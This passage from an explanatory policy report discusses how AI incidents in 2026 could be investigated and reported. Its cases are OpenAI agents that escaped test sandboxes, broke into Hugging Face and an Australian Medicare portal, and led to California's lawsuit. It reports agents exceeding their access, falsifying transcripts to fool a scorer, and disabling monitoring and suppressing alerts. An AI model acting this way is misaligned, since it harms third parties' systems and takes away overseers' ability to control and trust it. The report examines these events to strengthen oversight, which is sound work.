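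Microsoft had begun a security programme before the report and expanded it afterwards. It tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had cited. That September, Microsoft reported that it now kept its signing keys in special hardware and replaced them automatically. The report therefore achieved quite a lot without legal force, but Microsoft had strong reasons to listen because the US government was both a victim and a very large customer. Outsiders also had to rely on Microsoft's own account for much of the progress.

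On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissals ended the board's inquiry into a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

Nothing appears to have replaced it, and lawmakers were still proposing a successor in November 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has put an official in charge of designing a way for AI developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer, but receiving reports is different from investigating them independently.

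### Where the two boards differed

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | First access to wreckage, inspection of records, subpoenas | None |
| Control of the text | The NTSB alone writes the analysis, cause and recommendations | The board wrote its own report |
| Conflicts of interest | Full-time members; company experts help only with fact-finding | Part-time members, some employed by technology firms; members could stand aside |
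| Permanence | Created by statute | Created by executive order |

The Microsoft inquiry shows that a board can write a harsh report without subpoenas if the company cooperates, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when a company refuses.

Conflicts of interest were harder to avoid. The board's deputy chair was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, so Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, took her place for the review. One member can stand aside, but in a small industry most experts work for the company under review, a rival or a supplier. An AI board would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because few companies train frontier models.

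A statute protects the NTSB better than an executive order could, but not completely. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The agency still finished its inquiry into the Washington collision.

### Trade secrets and records an agent can change

A developer might object that aviation is a poor model because anyone can see the wreckage of a plane, while the evidence of an AI incident is on the company's own computers, contains its trade secrets, and may have been altered by the agents under investigation.

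Secrecy is the weaker half of the objection, because aircraft makers have trade secrets too and the NTSB limits what it publishes about them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a company that hands over privileged material from an internal review must identify it, and the NTSB then decides whether the public needs to see it. The company has to trust the NTSB's judgment, whereas OpenAI made the decision itself when it limited what METR could quote.

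Model weights need more care than engineering drawings, and a public board that held copies would be an attractive target. Its investigators could instead study the model on the developer's premises, but they would then depend on the developer's equipment.

Missing or altered records are a more serious problem, because a subpoena can't produce a record that doesn't exist. The NTSB investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system and found that no federal rule required such systems to record data during a crash. Skores (2026) writes in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that manufacturers therefore often can't report these crashes properly. Airliners, by contrast, must carry flight recorders. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' first message board when they rebuilt the package service, and a subpoena would not have recovered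 it.

Unlike a crashed aircraft, an AI agent may try to alter the record of what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do with their transcripts. The remedy is to keep a second record on a system the agents can't reach. In October 2026 three federal agencies recommended keeping tamper-resistant logs and preserving evidence after incidents, but their guidance is voluntary. Thubron explains in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go further and let the government order a company to preserve model weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation).

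Investigators could also compare the developer's logs with the victim's. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July attack, which OpenAI's agents would have had to alter separately. Such a comparison doesn't help when an agent breaks out of its sandbox without accessing anyone else's systems.

Aviation investigators cannot fly a destroyed aircraft again, but AI investigators could run the same model many times, changing one condition at a time. The model might behave differently if it recognised the test, however, and the company would need to have kept it in usable form. METR could not run such tests because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. On balance, the objection is a good reason to require better records but a poor reason to leave the inquiry to the developer.

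### The proposals of 2026

Senator Edward Markey has proposed the body that most resembles the NTSB. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. It could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it could not regulate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would also examine failures of government oversight and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

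On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. A majority of members would have to vote to open an inquiry, and the reviews would not assign legal liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* lists rules on conflicts of interest and access to information among the provisions but does not mention subpoena power. A statute would make this board harder to abolish than the one Biden created, but its place inside CISA would be awkward whenever an inquiry involved CISA's own work.

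An earlier bill, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department. Officials such as the commerce secretary and CISA's director would choose its members. Officials who choose a board's members can also influence what it investigates. Biden's order told the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, a Russian operation that reached several federal agencies, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board never investigated it.

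Both investigation boards would concentrate on major cyber incidents, so they would be poorly suited to investigating containment failures. Markey's board would cover federal civilian systems and private systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. It isn't clear that Hugging Face would qualify. In the May 2026 escapes, OpenAI's agents reached the internet but had not yet attacked anyone. Those escapes would probably count as near misses at most, and a board that relied on voluntary reports would learn of them only if OpenAI or one of its employees reported them.

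Markey's party will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could still veto them.

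## The Australian Medicare breach and the duty to report

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not notice the breach and learned of it twelve weeks later from an email OpenAI sent. No law seems to have required OpenAI to report it.

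### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The task was one of many the company uses to train its models to find and interpret public information, not a hacking test. The model was experimental, was never meant for release, and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

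The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to the statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

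Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login, which may explain how the agent got in. But OpenAI's fuller account came out three days after that article, and running commands and writing files on someone else's server is hard to describe as ordinary browsing.

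Banning internet access is an awkward remedy because the agent needed the web for its task. OpenAI now blocks the live internet for agents in this kind of research and gives them stored copies of web pages instead.

### Twelve weeks to the first email

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed its earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company took another four weeks to tell Australia. During those weeks, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's digest of news reports. OpenAI gave formal notice about a week after that meeting.

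OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show that staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay.

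The portal therefore stayed online with the flaw for 34 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. Five of those days were due to Services Australia's slow handling of the email, and the other 29 were due to OpenAI not reporting the breach.

OpenAI's notice was inaccurate despite the extra weeks. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Officials had also been too reassuring about three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles describes those visits as apparently "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting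 system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again on 6 October before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

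Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that the response was "not good enough" and said it is better to tell affected organisations early, even with partial information.

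Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also conceded, when asked, that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed. Hugging Face caught its intruders itself, but a government agency with a round-the-clock security centre did not. This concession matters more than his others for designing a reporting duty, because the developer may often be the only one who knows about a breach.

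By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was also reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from tests going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

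### What Australia has decided so far

The government had already ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing laws, responsibilities and information-sharing were adequate for an AI-driven cyber incident, but not how OpenAI had contained its agents. The department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had missed the breach. The government did not give the review to Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, whose independence is written into law (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

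On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. According to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026), he promised a regulator that could impose large fines, and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems.

The recommendation on reporting is weaker than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. It has published the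 review's recommendations but not its findings.

OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. According to Head Topics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What counts as a reportable incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has counterparts in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four things:

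- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

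The Medicare breach fits none of these. It injured nobody, and there is no sign that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet the injury criteria either, but whether it fits the last item is arguable. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer, during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control and that crude tricks do not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that an event doesn't qualify, the state may never learn of it.

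A developer must report a qualifying event to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings puts the limit at 24 hours if the event poses an imminent threat to the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The copy of the bill published by Sidley, another law firm, also allows members of the public to report incidents, so an employee or a victim could do so without the developer.

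New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that the period also starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a definite incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), reports state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so an incident involving an unreleased model can count. But legislators agreed to rewrite the law largely to match California's language, so a similar injury test probably applies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is too late to cover either breach.

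The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the event. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description fairly well, but an intrusion that reached only a statistics portal might not be "serious". In both cases, a developer could argue that the rules don't cover a model it never put on the European market.

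Australia had no equivalent rule. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says companies can currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Australian privacy law requires notice of some data breaches, but only from the organisation that holds the personal information, which has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The agent also apparently took no personal information. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that Services Australia had processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed breaches in the required time.

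| | Medicare breach covered? | Hugging Face breach covered? | Clock and deadline | Who is told | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Arguable, under the deception item only | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | Arguable, if the same definition applies | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonably believing it occurred | A state office | Not automatically |
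| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | Probably, if the rules reach unreleased models | Five days from learning of the model's role in a serious cyber breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |
| Australian privacy law | No, without personal information | No Australian breach known | 30 days to assess a suspected breach | The privacy regulator and the people affected | Not automatically |

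### Breaches that hurt nobody

The American definitions therefore don't cover the Medicare breach, and probably don't cover the attack on Hugging Face either. The injury test exists because agents misbehave often, mostly in trivial ways, and an office that received a report each time an agent ignored an instruction would soon stop reading the reports.

But an injury test makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. The agent in Australia found a standalone site with aggregate statistics. If the same behaviour had exposed a hospital's systems and interfered with treatment, the developer might have had to report it, even though its failure would have been the same. By then a report could help investigators, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

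A duty to report misaligned behaviour, as in the Australian recommendation, would have applied much earlier in the Hugging Face case. Some OpenAI staff knew of the escapes in May, so under any of the deadlines above, a regulator would have heard about them weeks before the July attack. Officials might not have understood the report or acted on it.

However, "misaligned behaviour" is broad and could include an agent that deletes the wrong file. A more workable trigger for reporting might be that an agent left its sandbox or entered someone else's system without permission, whether or not it did any harm. This would cover both breaches and the May escapes, and an outsider with the logs could check whether it had happened.

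According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include the victim or foreign governments. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, California should have known about it by 27 August, but Services Australia might still have waited until September for its email.

### Should developers report within 48 hours?

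A victim that learns of a breach early can fix the flaw and save its logs before its systems overwrite them. Services Australia took its portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. If OpenAI had had to report within 48 hours of 12 August, Australia would have been warned almost four weeks sooner. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that his company would already notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner", so a deadline near this length doesn't seem impossible to meet.

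Even so, the warning would have come 57 days after the agent got in, because the deadline is counted from when the developer finds out. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report, and has a small reason not to look through its old transcripts. A short deadline is much less effective without a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and paged staff for urgent review, but that is the company's own estimate.

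The first facts about an incident are often wrong, which is a fair objection to short reporting deadlines. Investigators may need days to find out which model acted and what it reached, and a mistaken alert wastes the recipient's time and may cause a shutdown. But the Medicare case gives little support for waiting, since OpenAI's notice was still wrong about the credentials after four weeks. It would be better to require less information in the first report. New York's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. Signatories to the EU Code send an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

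The effect on candour is harder to deal with. A company with two days to report to an authority that can fine it will probably have its lawyers write the report, and they will disclose as little as they can. If the two days start when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, staff may also hesitate to write down what they suspect. Keeping reports out of public records helps a little, but the company still has to fear the authority. Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. That seems a sensible exchange if the protection covers what the company reports and not the lapse that let the agent out, though the government has not yet settled the terms.

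A 48-hour deadline seems reasonable for a bare warning to the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, but too short for an explanation. Someone also has to read the warning, and OpenAI's email went unread for most of the first 48 hours in an inbox for tips from the public.

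## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Australia has not penalised OpenAI for what its agents did, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Bonta is relying on two general laws that are much older than AI, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances. No court has ruled on either claim, so the state's account of OpenAI's conduct is only alleged, except where OpenAI has confirmed the facts.

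### From inquiry to lawsuit

Other states acted before California. On 4 August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. They complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way", according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), though the letter could not force OpenAI to do so. On 21 August Alabama announced its own investigation and a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law.

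California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a post on the e-commerce blog Shopifreaks that summarises a Politico report. Bonta began a formal investigation around the start of September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

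OpenAI promised to provide information about the incident and its response. The state considers the answers to its subpoena thin and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena but instead sued about seven weeks after serving it. OpenAI may object that this was a short time to search its records, since its own review covers about 50 petabytes of data.

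The lawsuit gives the state better ways to get evidence. The state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge will settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times. Former staff may be important witnesses because the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, as KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports.

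### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It disclosed these in batches, including six incidents that CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered in September.

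CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 may not all be similar attacks, since an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there might also count as a loss of control. Victims may have known about the 50 or more unpublished incidents, because OpenAI had privately told over 100 organisations about incidents by early October. Outsiders can't tell how serious the unpublished incidents were without the details that the state says it asked for.

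The incidents the state describes include attacks or misuse involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state also cites activity involving the Australian government sites and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network.

Perhaps the most damaging allegation, reported by IBTimes UK, is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger security, an agent running an internal research model escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

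Two hours is about twice as long as OpenAI's August targets allow for handling such an alert. The company had not firmly promised to meet them, so the delay doesn't clearly break a promise, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had fixed the problem after July.

The state may have understated its case by alleging that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's own staff had warnings in May and June, and these are better evidence of carelessness than late notice from a victim.

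### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of these, and it doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A judge decides such cases without a jury.

A business practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks another law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. California's computer crime statute covers unauthorised access but applies to people who act knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and courts have had little chance to decide what a company knows when its AI agent breaks into a system. The state could point to the staff who knew about the earlier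 escapes, but knowing that agents can reach the internet is different from knowing that they will break into someone's servers.

A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. California courts disagree on the test. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the practice to go against a policy already found in legislation or the constitution.

If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, the state probably shouldn't object to every test run without the usual safeguards, because developers need such tests to learn what a model can do. Its better argument is that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a stronger sandbox, with staff ready to stop the run. OpenAI's later changes give this some support. By late August it required two layers of network isolation for high-risk code, and the state can ask why it hadn't done so earlier. OpenAI can answer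 that it didn't know about the flaws the agents used, though that is less convincing for the tests it restarted in July.

To prove that OpenAI's conduct was **fraudulent**, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead members of the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's published safety statements as evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI told people it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real damage. The judge would compare those statements with what OpenAI was doing when it made them. The alert logs and the decision to let the June test continue would matter a great deal because they could show whether the monitoring worked as described. KPBS reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important.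 The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which could help show that its public assurances were misleading.

OpenAI will probably argue that words such as "robust" are puffery, the legal term for ordinary corporate praise that nobody takes as a factual promise. Courts generally don't treat puffery as deceptive. A promise of "constant" oversight would be harder to defend that way, so much depends on OpenAI's exact wording. The dates of its statements matter too, since a statement about monitoring could have been accurate for the tests OpenAI was running at the time and wrong for later ones.

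The state also relies on material that OpenAI published after the breach. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cites a November research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither finding proves that an earlier promise was false, but both support the claim that the danger continues. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky.

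### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that interferes with rights the public shares, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. It must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI helped cause it.

It may be hard to show that the incidents affected enough people. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking skill, and reported no effect on other customers' models or packages. The state therefore emphasises the risk of future attacks "on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", as quoted by KPBS. No agent is known to have damaged any of these during OpenAI's tests.

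A court can act against a threatened nuisance before the harm occurs, but generally only if the harm is probable. A count of 80 escapes could matter because it would make another seem likely, though it wouldn't show that the next one would reach a hospital. The state also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments, which is a good reply to the argument that the victims should have had better security.

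The nuisance claim suits OpenAI's conduct quite well in one respect, because OpenAI ran these agents itself, on its own systems. Governments have also brought nuisance cases against makers of lead paint and opioids, but those companies could answer that the harm came later, when other people used their products.

If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate, or end, the nuisance. Abatement usually means cleaning up when the nuisance is polluted land, but OpenAI would have to change how it runs tests, since a clean-up at Hugging Face would not prevent another escape. Abatement can be expensive. Several California cities and counties won an order requiring three companies to pay into a fund to remove lead paint hazards from homes, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million.

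### Why SB 53 is not a separate claim

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating nuisances, but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which allows penalties 400 times as large. The press coverage of the suit doesn't mention SB 53 either. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law covers violations of other laws, or it could amend the complaint.

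Bonta may have avoided suing under SB 53 because the known incidents mostly fall outside its reporting categories. The law's requirement that a company follow its published safety framework is a more promising basis for a claim, since the state says OpenAI ignored its own policies. But those policies were internal, and a company can break an internal rule without breaching its published framework. To prove a breach of the framework, the state might need the records it accuses OpenAI of withholding.

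Judges also have decades of decisions to guide them on unfair competition and nuisance, while SB 53 is less than a year old. The front page doesn't cite Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI either, though it apparently contained binding security commitments. He may be saving it for later, or its terms may be too general to help.

### What the penalties could add up to

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total is $400,000. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it was spending more than that every day to review its old tests.

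The law doesn't define a single violation, so the judge has to choose what to count. The possible choices lead to very different totals:

| What the judge counts | Number | Most that both defendants could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents OpenAI had made public | 27 | $135,000 |
| Losses of control admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
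| Agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | About 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californians who saw a misleading statement (hypothetical number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The larger totals are unlikely but conceivable. In a California case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, judges counted individual misleading communications as violations, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. Because one false statement can reach many people, this way of counting gives the state a financial reason to emphasise deception. A very large total could still violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

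The $2,500 is also a maximum. The judge would consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how much the defendants can afford. OpenAI will probably argue that the foundation shouldn't pay because it didn't run the tests. If that argument succeeded, every figure in the table would be halved. Florida, which sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June and also pleaded public nuisance, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

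California also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair practices and to give up the resulting profits. Both amounts may be hard to calculate. Hugging Face presumably spent money cleaning up after the attack, but OpenAI didn't receive that money, so an order to return money would probably not cover the cost. The research model behind most of the attack was never on sale, so OpenAI has no profits from selling it to give up. The state might argue that false assurances about safety won customers for OpenAI's other products, but it would need evidence that buyers cared about those assurances.

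### What an injunction could require

The injunction probably matters more than the penalties, since they may be small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. At his press conference, Bonta said he wanted the court to ensure that any further development or testing is safe.

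An order simply to test "safely" would be as hard to check as a promise of "strict control". A company that can be punished for disobeying an order has to be able to tell what the order requires. The known failures suggest some more exact terms:

- High-risk tests may have no route to the internet, including through other internal services.
- A run must stop automatically when an agent leaves its sandbox, and only a named senior employee may restart it.
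- OpenAI must keep its logs for a fixed period on systems the agents cannot reach.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general and any affected organisation about an escape within a set number of hours.

The automatic stop would have applied on both 27 June and 20 September. False alarms would sometimes interrupt harmless work. That seems acceptable for tests with the safeguards removed, though perhaps not for every routine training run.

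The attorney general's office would normally check whether OpenAI was complying, but it probably employs few people who can read an AI agent's logs. The judge might therefore appoint an independent monitor at OpenAI's expense. The monitor would need direct access to the logs, because a monitor who saw only OpenAI's summaries would have much the same problem the state has had with its subpoena.

Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A year-long breach would cost about $2.2 million, which might not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The judge's power to punish contempt and the publicity are greater threats. Bonta could request a preliminary injunction to restrict OpenAI before the trial, but he would have to persuade the judge that the state was likely to win. A consent order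 could bring changes sooner, if the two sides can agree on terms.

### OpenAI's reply and likely defences

OpenAI says it has responded to the problem extensively and transparently. Its fullest statement, reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. If the independent report is METR's, it is weak evidence against the state's claims, because its agreed scope excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident.

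OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS. METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

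Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse the companies of having no realistic plan to prevent harm. Their examples include a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. As private plaintiffs, the groups must show that they lost money or property, which Bonta doesn't have to do.

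A company can't normally avoid liability by showing that its competitors behaved the same way, but that argument could help OpenAI where the judge has to decide what was reasonable. If careful developers suffer similar escapes, it is harder to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable. The state's best answer is that OpenAI kept testing after receiving specific warnings in May and June. Bonta's office also says it is monitoring the rest of the industry, so other suits may follow.

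OpenAI might also use arguments it has made in another case. On 18 November it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot conversations, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

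Most of these defences would be less useful against California, because the case concerns a server break-in rather than a conversation, and neither of the state's claims depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could still defend some of its safety statements as opinions, or argue that no law specified how strong a sandbox had to be. It could also blame the unknown software flaws and the agents' unexpected behaviour. Bonta has already rejected blaming the machines and said that OpenAI is responsible.

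OpenAI may do better by arguing that an injunction is unnecessary. Courts use injunctions to prevent future harm, so the company can point to its changes since July. The two-hour delay on 20 September could therefore matter more than its seemingly minor immediate consequences suggest.

The case has hardly begun. Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Coverage up to the following day mentions no answer from OpenAI in court and no ruling. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, which puts OpenAI's deadline in mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI could begin by arguing that the state has no case even if every allegation is true. The judge would then have to decide, before the state had seen any of the logs, whether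 nuisance law covers AI testing.

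## How the US Federal Trade Commission made data security enforceable

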